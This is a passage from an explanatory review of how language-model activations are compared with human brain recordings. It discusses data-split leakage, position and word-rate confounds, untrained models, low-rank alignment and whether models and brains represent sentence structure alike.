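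Csaba and colleagues also made the language models choose moves without writing out any reasoning. The models then won far fewer games, but the activations of the best-matching one, a Qwen model, predicted brain activity almost as well, so the reasoning that helped the models win contributed little to their resemblance to the brain. The match also held when the researchers shuffled the order of the activations within a level of the game. Lynn takes this to mean that the match depends on how a model represents the screen at each moment. That follows only if each activation stayed paired with the brain activity from the same moment. If the shuffling broke up these pairs, the match must come from features that stay the same throughout a level, such as its layout.

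## Could something simpler explain the match with brain activity?

The match between language models and the brain activity of people playing video games may come from features that stay the same throughout a level. Comparisons that use text face a similar problem. The sentences of a passage share a topic, and brain activity changes slowly whatever a person is reading, so an encoding model can score well without capturing much about how people understand language. Researchers disagree about how much of the match remains once they account for these factors.

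### How shuffled data leak the answer

Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other. Part of the resemblance comes from the text, because neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same thing. The rest comes from slow changes unrelated to the text, for example when a reader gets tired or the scanner's signal drifts. Suppose someone reads three passages of four sentences each, and one voxel responds as follows:

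| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Passage B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Passage C | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A researcher might hold back the second sentence of each passage for testing. The voxel's activity for these sentences was 6, 1 and 9. Averaging its activity for the sentences before and after each one gives predictions of 5.5, 2 and 8. Their correlation with the recorded values is above 0.99, although this rule uses no information about the words. If the researcher holds back the whole of passage C instead, there are no neighbouring sentences to average. The best remaining guess for each of its four sentences is 4, the average of the other two passages, so the predictions can't follow the rises and falls within the passage.

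Researchers call a split shuffled if sentences from one passage can end up in both the training and the test data, and contiguous if each passage stays whole. Shuffled splits can inflate a language model's brain score. The model receives the earlier sentences of a passage as context, so its activations for sentences in the same passage resemble each other. The regression can then learn roughly how active a voxel was during each passage and use this to predict the voxel's response to test sentences from that passage.

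### Which of the 2021 results survived?

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) used shuffled splits and found that GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the study's three datasets. One contains fMRI recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time, another contains electrode recordings of five people reading 52 unconnected sentences, and the third contains fMRI recordings of five people listening to eight stories.

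For comparison with GPT-2 XL, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of inputs that contains no language at all. Each sentence has its own column in the table, with a high value in its own row and lower values in the rows of its neighbours in the same passage. Sentences from different passages have nothing in common. To find out how much of GPT-2 XL's success these inputs could account for, the researchers used this formula:

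share = 1 − (R²<sub>both</sub> − R²<sub>simple</sub>) / R²<sub>GPT</sub>

R² is the proportion of variance in the test recordings that a regression predicts. Suppose GPT-2 XL predicts 4 percent of the variance, the simple inputs predict 3 percent, and the two together predict 4.5 percent. GPT-2 XL then adds 1.5 percentage points to what the simple inputs predict alone. The simple inputs therefore account for 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5 percent, of what GPT-2 XL predicts.

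With shuffled splits, the wordless inputs predicted brain activity during the passages better than GPT-2 XL did. They accounted for 82 percent of what GPT-2 XL predicted in one passage experiment and 63 percent in the other. For the stories, their R² was about 100 times GPT-2 XL's. The leak was smaller in the electrode recordings, where the wordless inputs accounted for 57 percent of what GPT-2 XL predicted.

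The leak also affected which layers looked best. In the passage experiments, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Anyone who used the shuffled scores to find the layers that most resemble the brain would have chosen the wrong ones.

Sentences in a passage also resemble each other in meaning, so the wordless inputs probably predict some brain activity that the language itself caused. These results therefore don't show that most of the original score was an artefact. But a shuffled split can't separate this activity from slow drift, and if wordless inputs can beat a model's score, that score is not evidence that the model processes language as people do.

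Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the work to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026). They also tried different ways of combining the activations of a sentence's tokens. Most of the main results from 2021 did not hold with contiguous splits:

| Result in 2021 | With contiguous splits |
|---|---|
| GPT-type models predict brain activity better than other language models | No consistent advantage |
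| Models rank similarly in all three datasets | Rankings of context-sensitive models mostly unrelated |
| Models that are better at next-word prediction have higher brain scores | No significant relation among context-sensitive models |
| Untrained transformers have surprisingly high brain scores | Position and word rate account for nearly all of the score |
| Context-sensitive models do better than static word embeddings | Holds in all three datasets |

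Static word embeddings, such as GloVe, give each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. They predict both the next word and brain activity poorly, so a graph that includes them shows a relation between the two abilities even if there is none among the better models. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken that relation as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

A second cause of the apparent advantage of GPT-type models was that many researchers represent a sentence by the activation of its last token, which in the passage data is always a full stop. With this method, GPT-type models significantly outperformed models like BERT in 51 percent of comparisons, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations of all the tokens instead, the figure was below 10 percent.

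### How much can position and word rate predict?

GPT-2 XL still predicted some brain activity with contiguous splits, so Feghhi and colleagues looked for properties of the text that could explain what was left. They began with the position of each sentence in its passage and its number of words, then added more complex properties. The table shows the percentage of variance each regression predicted in the two passage experiments:

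| Inputs to the regression | 96 passages | 72 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| The above and static word embeddings | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| The above, word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| All of these inputs, including GPT-2 XL | 3.19 | 4.49 |

In the experiment with 72 passages, position, length and static embeddings predicted more of the brain activity than GPT-2 XL did. In the other experiment, GPT-2 XL predicted clearly more than they did. Adding GPT-2 XL to all the simpler inputs improved the prediction by 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.24 in the other. This small gain is the best candidate for something only the full model captures.

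However, some of the "simpler" inputs still depend on language models. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence's structure by averaging GPT-2 XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different words. The first two rows are safer evidence because replacing their static embeddings with GloVe gave similar results.

The 2026 analysis found that simple inputs accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL predicted in all three datasets. In the passage data, position, word rate and GloVe accounted for more than 85 percent. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 80 percent for the unconnected sentences and nearly 100 percent for the stories, although GPT-2 XL predicted very little of the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to these inputs significantly improved the prediction in only 3.4 percent of voxels and 4.7 percent of electrodes. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the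 passage data are unsuitable for deciding whether word meaning or sentence structure drives the match.

A signal that follows word position may still reflect comprehension. When people read a sentence word by word, activity at many electrodes rises steadily, and earlier research links this rise to building up the sentence's meaning. A regression on word position would predict the rise without explaining it. Position could therefore account for a model's brain score even if the brain activity reflects language processing.

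The comparison may also put large models at a disadvantage. GPT-2 XL supplies 1,600 numbers for each sentence, but the larger passage experiment has only 384 sentences. Even with a penalty on large weights, the regression may fit some noise, which would lower GPT-2 XL's score on new sentences. Inputs with just a few numbers largely avoid this problem.

### Why untrained models seemed to match the brain

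An untrained model has random weights, so it has learned nothing about language. Schrimpf and colleagues found that such models still predicted brain activity fairly well. They suggested that the transformer design itself might make a network's computations more like the brain's.

Feghhi and colleagues worked out how an untrained network can carry information about position and length. GPT-2 XL adds a list of numbers to each token to mark its place in the text. Before training, these lists are random, but every token in the same place gets the same list. Sentences that occupy the same position in different passages therefore have similar activations.

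Adding up a model's activations over a sentence gives a rough count of its tokens. Each layer contains a function that passes positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces negative ones nearly to zero, so random numbers that average zero when they enter have a positive average when they leave. If each token contributes 0.1 on average, the total is 0.8 for a sentence of 8 tokens and 1.4 for one of 14.

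In the 2026 analysis, position and word rate accounted for more than 98 percent of what untrained GPT-2 XL predicted in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these two features didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel or electrode. These datasets therefore no longer provide evidence that the transformer design is brain-like. This is consistent with Raugel and colleagues' finding that untrained models don't match the order of processing in the brain.

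### How far does the criticism reach?

Hadidi and colleagues first released their larger analysis in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. Its summary concluded that interesting connections between models and brains in the three datasets were "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". Nastase (2025), in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but feared that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Nastase has a stake here, having proposed that language models can serve as a theory of how the brain handles language.

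Nastase checked a selection of well-known studies, which he acknowledged were the ones he knew best, and found that most had used contiguous splits or tested on entirely new stories. A broader count in the final version of the paper supports him, with only one of 28 studies that used other datasets having shuffled its data. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies in all that had shuffled, and only one of these stated it clearly. Guo and colleagues' study of *The Little Prince* is also sound in this respect.

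His second objection was that some of the lost results appear in other datasets. Caucheteux and King found a relation between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings from about 100 people and MEG recordings from 95. Antonello and Huth found it in people who had each listened to five hours of stories. The three disputed datasets have only five to ten participants each, and much of their material consists of short, artificial texts.

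Nastase also questioned Schrimpf and colleagues' decision to use only voxels in the language network. Areas in this network may be highly active during every sentence, but an encoding model can succeed only where activity varies between sentences. Simple inputs might predict activity unusually well in these areas and less well elsewhere.

Hadidi and colleagues accepted much of this. In the final version, they limit their conclusions to the three datasets and say that research on other datasets leans towards a positive relation between next-word prediction and brain scores. They also fix a small leak that Nastase had spotted in their own analysis, where they had standardised the model's activations using the test data as well as the training data.

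The larger studies show that shuffling alone doesn't explain the relation between prediction and brain scores. Position and word rate could still partly explain the scores themselves. Many studies control for word rate, but few accounted for position before 2023, when Antonello and colleagues noticed that brain activity changes systematically during the first 100 seconds of a story.

### Does prediction explain the fit, or do rich features?

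If models that predict the next word better do match the brain better, one explanation is that the brain also works by predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth proposed another in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024). To predict words well, a network has to pick up grammar, meaning, topic and much else. These features would help to predict the activity of any system that represents language in detail, whether or not that system predicts the next word. On this view, a network that learned equally rich features from some other task should match the brain about as well.

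Under both explanations, the same models should match brain activity best, so comparing more models won't easily distinguish them. Researchers can instead compare the layers of one model. If prediction explains the match, layers that predict words better should have higher brain scores.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared surprisal with brain scores across the 12 layers of multilingual BERT. They used the Mandarin, English and French recordings of *The Little Prince* that Guo and colleagues also used, and calculated surprisal at each layer by attaching the model's output stage to it. Surprisal fell from layer to layer, most sharply at the last, while brain scores changed direction partway through.

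Yang and colleagues also tested whether the match depends on how much a layer compresses its information. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of values needed to locate one activation among the others. A winding mountain road runs through three-dimensional space, for instance, but one number, the distance along the road, can locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth layer and didn't follow the brain scores either.

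This is weak evidence against prediction in the brain. BERT uses the words after a given word as well as those before it, so its surprisal measures how well the word fits the whole sentence, not how well a listener could have predicted it. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and a newer model, Mistral, elsewhere in the study, but measured surprisal and dimensionality only in multilingual BERT. A fairer test would measure next-word surprisal layer by layer in a GPT-type model.

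Their comparison with static embeddings is more direct evidence that features matter. FastText, which like GloVe ignores context, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT's last layer in all three languages. But FastText and BERT differ in training, vocabulary and use of context, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with its input, which doesn't yet include context. In English, the last layer did better overall and predicted activity that the input could not in 46 of 416 brain regions. No region showed the reverse. Context therefore improves the predictions, but much of the fit comes from information about individual words.

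Yang and colleagues found no sign that early layers match regions that process sound while later layers match regions that process meaning. They looked for an order across places in the brain, whereas the orderly sequences that Goldstein and colleagues and Raugel and colleagues reported were in time, which fMRI is too slow to detect. Yang and colleagues also gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and Raugel and colleagues found that the sequence depended strongly on context. Correlations averaged over whole brain networks never exceeded 0.04, so real differences between layers would have been hard to see.

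### A full fit from a few dimensions

A brain score doesn't show how much of a model's activation it depends on. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) measured this for five trained language models and an untrained GPT-2. It used electrode recordings of people hearing a podcast or watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recordings of people listening to stories.

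Their method, reduced-rank regression, starts with an ordinary encoding model. If X is the table of activations and W the table of weights, the predicted brain activity is XW. Paris and Finn found the k patterns across electrodes or voxels that account for most of this predicted activity and put them in a table V. They then calculated:

A = WV

Each column of A contains the weights for combining a model's activations into a single number. XA therefore describes each word with k numbers instead of the 1,600 that GPT-2 XL uses. The researchers fitted a new encoding model to these k numbers and increased k until the predictions stopped improving.

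Just 1 to 3 percent of the original dimensions, or about 16 to 48 for GPT-2 XL, recovered the full score for predicting brain activity, and sometimes improved the predictions. Principal component analysis usually needed hundreds, so the directions in which a language model's activations vary most are not the ones that best predict brain activity.

The selected dimensions also worked for new people. When Paris and Finn selected the dimensions using all participants but one, then fitted only the final weights to the remaining person, the score was nearly as high as before. Dimensions from one dataset helped less with another, partly because the texts differed. The shared dimensions are evidence that the regression isn't just fitting noise separately in each participant. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) likewise found that the correlation between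 models and fMRI recordings remains after reducing the number of dimensions.

Even so, a high score leaves almost all of the model untested. Two models could share the 20 or so dimensions that predict the recordings and have little else in common. Paris and Finn note that the small number may come from the recordings, which could contain too little detail to reveal more. A small number therefore doesn't show that the brain activity itself is simple. Both the match and the mismatch could be broader than current recordings can show.

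In all three datasets, sentence position was easier to read from these few dimensions than from an equal number of principal components, at least when few of either were used. Position may therefore contribute to the match in long, natural recordings too. The same was true of GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word, which gives some support to the view that prediction matters. But neither result shows what produces the score, because features of speech tend to occur together. For example, Paris and Finn could read the loudness of the speech from these dimensions, although the language models had received only a written transcript.

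*Back to the Feature*, another study of electrode recordings, proposes making this kind of analysis standard, so that researchers report both a single score and which dimensions of a model match the brain.

### Would the right model get the best score?

Researchers usually assume that the model with the best score is the most brain-like. They can't check this directly, because nobody knows the correct model of the brain. But they can generate data from a known model and see whether that model scores best, a test called model recovery.

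In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) did this with 20 vision models and a dataset in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. They fitted weights to each model's activations so that its choices matched 4.5 million human judgements as closely as possible, and made its choices as variable as people's. Then they used one model to generate artificial judgements, fitted all 20 models to these from scratch, and recorded which best predicted new judgements from the same source.

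Guessing would identify the right model 5 percent of the time. The comparison did much better and improved with more data, but its success rate levelled off below 80 percent even with millions of judgements. It also made systematic mistakes, selecting some models too often and others too rarely. Much of the problem came from the fitted weights, which can make different models look alike by changing which images each model treats as similar.

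Encoding models for language also fit separate weights for each candidate model, so the same risk applies. The 80 percent figure doesn't carry over, because it depends on the models, the task and the amount of noise. Recovering the correct model should be harder in brain studies of language, which have hundreds or thousands of samples, whereas Avitan and Golan had millions. Their simulation was also easier than a real study in one respect, because the correct model was always among the candidates. In a real study, all the candidates could be wrong, and one would still come first.

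A stricter test could separate models that have equal scores. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. Models with very different designs and training matched most visual areas about equally well. With fitted weights, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

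Höfling and colleagues then considered how each area relates to all the others. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, resembles some areas more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. An invented example shows how a model can match V1 and still get the pattern wrong:

| Similarity to one person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
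| Model layer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The layer matches V1 as well as the other person's V1 does, but the correlation between the two rows is only 0.06. Höfling and colleagues found that even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce the real patterns, and that models with equivalent scores could differ sharply in how well they reproduced them. This is a problem for Cao and Yamins's proposal that a model is good enough if it predicts a brain as well as another brain does, because some vision models meet that standard area by area and still have the wrong relations between areas.

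The same question can be asked about language, but we can't answer it from these results. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied a similar test to six small language models, each with fewer than two billion weights, using recordings from three datasets. Jia also compared each model with demanding controls. One control used random numbers that changed as slowly as the real activations. Another shifted the real activations along the text, so that each word was paired with a different word's activations. A model had to pass four tests, which included beating every control and reproducing the relations between brain areas. No model passed any of them.

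This is much weaker evidence against language models than it appears. The model's predictions correlated positively with brain activity in only 35 of Jia's 414 comparisons. Jia mostly failed to find the match that other researchers report, so the analysis can't show that simple controls explain that match. Paris and Finn used two of the same datasets and kept only electrodes whose activity language models predicted significantly better than they predicted time-shifted recordings. Electrodes from both datasets passed this test, which is close to one of Jia's own controls.

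Jia also checked whether brain recordings themselves pass the test of relations between areas. In one dataset, recordings from one session passed as a model of another session. In the podcast recordings, one listener's brain failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure on those recordings is weak evidence against it. A fair version of the test for language would need recordings in which one person's brain reliably passes as a model of another's, and language models that already predict those recordings well.

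## Do models and brains represent sentence structure in the same way?

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. The difference comes from syntax, which *Neuroscience of Syntax* (Fedorenko, 2025) defines as a system of constraints on how words combine into phrases and sentences. English relies heavily on word order to show who did what to whom. Other languages order words more freely and use prefixes or suffixes instead. In linguistics, the agent is the participant that acts, and the patient is the participant affected by the action.

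Even an unordered list of the words in a sentence would predict some of a listener's brain activity, because people think of different things when they hear about dogs than when they hear about interest rates. If language models match the brain only in representing what words mean, they could still combine words quite differently from the brain.

### How much of the match survives scrambling?

Most comparisons of models and brains use stories or passages, where sentences that differ in structure nearly always differ in their words too. People can also usually guess the structure from the words alone. Anyone who sees "postman", "dog" and "bit" in any order can guess who bit whom. Activations that depend on context usually predict brain activity better than static word embeddings, but this may be because neighbouring words help identify which meaning of "mouse" is intended, rather than because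 the activations represent sentence structure.

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used fMRI recordings of ten people reading 627 sentences, from the same two passage experiments that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They fitted an encoding model to predict brain activity from GPT-2 XL's activations for the original sentences. They then gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the test sentences and measured how well the encoding model predicted the activity of people who had read the originals.

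| What GPT-2 XL received | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The sentence with two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| The sentence in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.28 |
| Only its nouns | 0.21 |
| Only its function words, such as "in" and "every" | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
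| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the whole sentence lowered the correlation by only 24 percent, while removing the content words lowered it by 83 percent. The pattern was similar when Kauf and colleagues also fitted the encoding model to altered sentences, so it didn't appear just because those sentences were unlike the training data. They conclude that the match comes mainly from word meanings.

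However, Kauf and colleagues divided individual sentences, not whole passages, between the training and test data, so their scores share the weakness of other shuffled splits. Content words indicate which passage a sentence comes from, even in reverse order, which may be why another sentence from the same passage did as well as a paraphrase. In about half the cases the "other" sentence was the original, because the test data contained no alternative, but the pattern held in a version where this happened only 17 percent of the time. The leak probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Feghhi and colleagues held back entire passages, static word embeddings still improved the predictions, and word senses and sentence structure added little more.

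The small effect of scrambling doesn't show that the brain ignores word order. The participants read every sentence in its normal order, and the words in one of these sentences, about beekeepers who conserve plants that produce pollen, fit together sensibly in only one way. A test of structure needs sentences whose words could sensibly fit together in more than one way.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

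In *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences for this purpose, in six sets of 18. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details such as a time or place, and others replace the subject, verb or object. The most important variants swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

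Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which recorded brain activity in voxels only 1.6 millimetres across. Most saw each sentence four times, and the researchers occasionally asked questions to check that participants were paying attention. Fodor and colleagues then compared four kinds of model using representational similarity analysis, which works even for a model that doesn't turn a sentence into a single list of numbers.

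The simplest averages the static embeddings of a sentence's words and ignores their order. The second kind consists of five transformers, whose correlations with the brain the researchers averaged. The third is a graph that links each action to its participants, and the similarity of two sentences depends on how many pieces their graphs share. The fourth is a hybrid. GPT-4 first labels the parts of each sentence by role, such as verb, agent, patient or location. The hybrid then averages the static embeddings within each role and compares the two sentences role by role:

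similarity = Σ<sub>r</sub> w<sub>r</sub>s<sub>r</sub> / Σ<sub>r</sub> w<sub>r</sub>

If both sentences have role r, s<sub>r</sub> is 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the words that fill it. If only one sentence has the role, s<sub>r</sub> is 0. The weight w<sub>r</sub> is 3 for the verb, 2 for each main participant and 0.5 for details such as time. Suppose "dog" and "man" have a cosine similarity of 0.3. For "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", s<sub>r</sub> is 1.5 for the verb and 0.8 for both the agent and the patient, so the overall similarity is (4.5 + 1.6 + 1.6)/7 = 1.1. Two identical sentences would score 1.5. The word average is the same for both sentences about the dog and the man.

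Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and the word average did almost exactly as well as the transformers. Most of these pairs come from different sets, so their words alone are enough to tell them apart. The results were very different for the 918 pairs within a set, which share many of their words. For these pairs, Fodor and colleagues also compared the models with similarity ratings from 486 people who had not been in the scanner:

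| Model | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |

A negative correlation means that the sentence pairs a model treats as more similar tend to produce less similar brain activity. For example, the word average treats "The dog bit the man" as more similar to "The man bit the dog", which has the same words, than to "The angry dog bit the man in the park", which has extra ones. If brain activity is more alike for the two sentences in which the dog does the biting, the model and the brain rank the two pairs in opposite orders. Fodor and colleagues designed their sentences so that shared words and shared meaning would often conflict in this way. The word average's negative correlation is therefore evidence that brain activity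 depends on more than which words a sentence contains. The transformers' correlation is much closer to zero, so the similarities they assign are nearly unrelated to those in brain activity.

Fodor and colleagues predicted before the experiment that the hybrid would do best, then the transformers, then the word average. The same order appeared in every part of the language network. But even the hybrid's correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in brain similarity.

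### What the reviewers disputed

The reviewers noticed that, for the matched pairs, the correlation between people's own similarity ratings and the brain data was close to zero, between those of the transformers and the hybrid. By this test, human judgements of meaning do not match the brain data much better than the transformers do. Fodor and colleagues reply that the raters were not the people who were scanned, and that they did a different task. The raters compared two sentences and paid attention to the wording, whereas the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. This may explain the result, but some doubt remains about how far the brain similarities reflect meaning.

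The correlations could partly reflect what the sentences look like. Long sentences produced similar brain activity whatever they were about, and the graph model's correlation was highest in the visual cortex. Fodor and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis while controlling for sentence length and for activity in the visual cortex. The pattern across the four models remained, and the transformers' correlations fell more than those of the graph and hybrid models. One reviewer pointed out that the correlations for the models with explicit structure also shrank outside the visual cortex.

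The results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. With a different measure, the same graphs matched the brain much less closely. A second hybrid, which took the roles from the graphs instead of GPT-4, also did poorly, as did diagrams of grammar alone. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have grammatical diagrams of the same shape, so such diagrams would probably miss the difference. These poor matches show that explicit structure is not enough for a good match, and that the success of the best hybrid may depend on details of its design.

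Results also varied across transformers and across layers. One of the five transformers had a positive correlation. Fodor and colleagues examined Llama 3 layer by layer and found that the first two layers resembled the word average, the next two had slightly positive correlations, and the rest had negative ones. The early layers' success may have had little to do with meaning. Across all pairs, the best layer was near the start of the network before the researchers controlled for visual similarity, and around layer 28 afterwards.

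A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* wanted pairs that differ only in structure, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used more varied sentences, with many degrees of similarity. The choice is reasonable because the test depends on comparing swapped pairs with other kinds of pair, but it makes it harder to tell which difference between the sentences produced a result.

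The same reviewer argued that a poor match doesn't show that transformers fail to represent syntax. Fodor and colleagues agree, and limit their claim to how activations are arranged. This limit is necessary because when they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the matched sentences were in meaning, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any other method. The hybrid that best matched the brain also relied on GPT-4 to identify who did what.

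### Information that is present but has little influence

A model can encode information that barely affects how similar its representations of different sentences are. Suppose a network represents a sentence about a dog and a man with ten numbers, each 1 or −1. Seven depend on the words, two on whether the sentence is active or passive, and one on whether the dog or the man is the agent.

| Compared with "The dog bit the man" | Numbers that differ | Cosine similarity |
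|---|---|---|
| "The man bit the dog" | 1 | 0.8 |
| "The man was bitten by the dog" | 2 | 0.6 |

In this network, the sentence with the opposite meaning has the more similar representation. But the tenth number in each representation encodes who bit whom, and a later layer could use it to answer a question. Representational similarity analysis would give that number only a tenth of the weight, while an encoding model could give it much more.

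In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four real models: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, a version of Llama 2 and Persimmon, a model with 8 billion weights. They started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". In all four models, the activations for this sentence were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer". In ratings from 117 people, the passive sentence was the closer of the two.

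The researchers asked people to judge similarity but took the models' similarities directly from their activations, so the two measures are not fully comparable. GPT-4's ratings in the study by Fodor and colleagues agree well with people's, which suggests that a language model can also give more weight to roles when the task requires it. Denning and colleagues chose not to ask the models questions, because an answer also depends on whether the model understands the question. They also excluded models trained with human feedback, so their results apply to base models.

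In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for any trace of the roles, however small. They wrote 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and a passive version that begins "It was the milk that was given". They then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off, to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. They used ten structures for training and the other two for testing, so the classifier could not rely on a shortcut such as the word "by".

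From a layer's activations, the classifier's accuracy was usually below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best layer, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the structures in the test, so the classifier had not found a general rule. From the attention weights of one head in BERT, its accuracy was 79 percent. In this head, the verb's attention weight was higher for the agent than for the patient across most of the structures. For comparison, about 70 percent of people rated sentence pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles.

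The weak result for activations doesn't prove that they lack the information, as Denning and colleagues acknowledge. A linear classifier can miss a pattern that a network could use. Their classifier received the difference between the activations for two sentences. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. If pairs come in both orders, the difference is 0 when the giver stays the same and either 2 or −2 when the giver changes, so no single cut-off separates the two cases.

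The researchers could run the attention-head test only on BERT, because heads in the other three models can't use words that come later. Even in BERT, finding that a head's weights reflect roles doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on that head.

### Do attention heads match the brain?

Attention heads move information between words, so they are a natural place to look for sentence structure. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) used the outputs of BERT's 144 heads, called transformations, to predict fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories. The transformations predicted brain activity about as well as the layers' activations did, although the transformations and activations were almost uncorrelated.

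Kumar and colleagues also tested classical syntactic features, which label each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. The transformations predicted brain activity better than these labels in nine of ten language areas, and in almost all areas they also did better than a measure of effort from a program that analyses sentences word by word. GPT-2 gave a similar overall pattern, so the result doesn't depend on BERT's access to later words.

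In ordinary stories, much of an attention head's advantage over the labels could come from word meaning. The head's output is a weighted sum of information from other words, so it includes some of their meaning, while the labels contain almost none. The advantage may therefore be compatible with the finding that models with explicit structure match the brain better than transformers.

Kumar and colleagues got a more informative result about structure by reducing each head's output to a single number, its overall strength, which removes most of the content. These 144 numbers still predicted activity in the temporal lobe better than both the syntactic labels and static word embeddings. In the angular gyrus, a higher-level area, static embeddings did better. In some language areas, heads that captured certain grammatical relations more clearly also predicted brain activity better. These results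 suggest that, at least in some areas, part of the match comes from how words relate to each other. But they are correlations from natural stories, and a head's strength may still depend on which words are present.

Kumar and colleagues and Fodor and colleagues can both be right, because an encoding model can pick out the attention heads that help predict brain activity, while Fodor and colleagues compared whole activations. A more direct test would fit an encoding model to sentences with matched words and check whether it predicts the effect of swapping roles in new sentences. This test would probably need many more than 108 sentences.

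### Phrases and sentences in layers and brain regions

Another method uses rhythm to separate levels of structure. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 Chinese speakers as they heard four syllables a second. Every two syllables made a phrase and every four made a sentence. Activity that tracks phrases should therefore rise and fall twice a second, and activity that tracks sentences once a second.

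An and colleagues gave the same kind of material to six language models, treating each syllable as lasting a quarter of a second. They looked for units whose activity had a stronger phrase or sentence rhythm than when the syllables came in random order. In each model, layers with many sentence units also had many phrase units, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. These layers were early in Gemma, in the middle of GPT-2 and late in Llama. In the brain, phrase responses became less common from the primary auditory cortex to the inferior frontal gyrus, while sentence responses became more common. Across 12 regions, the two kinds of response were not significantly correlated in either hemisphere. An and colleagues conclude that models process phrases and sentences together, while the brain separates them.

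The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. With 12 regions, a correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to reach significance, so the brain results don't establish that the two levels are independent. Phrase and sentence processing could also look more closely linked in the models than they are, because a unit that is active only at the first syllable of every sentence produces equally strong signals at one and two cycles a second, even if it doesn't respond to phrases.

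Shain, Kean and colleagues, in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, found that sensitivity to both syntax and meaning is spread across the language network rather than confined to separate areas. This doesn't necessarily conflict with An and colleagues' finding, because they compared phrases with sentences and included regions outside the language network, such as the auditory cortex and the hippocampus. Some of the separation they found may therefore be between those regions and the language network, rather than within the network.

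An and colleagues also compared the rhythms of individual model units with those of individual electrodes. The average correlation was higher in the left hemisphere than in the right for every model. For sentences, the left-hemisphere average was 0.65 for GPT-2 and 0.51 for Llama 3.1. These averages include only the 100 strongest correlations for each model, so they show how closely the best-matching units resemble the brain but are weak evidence about the model as a whole.

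## Do more capable language models become more human-like?

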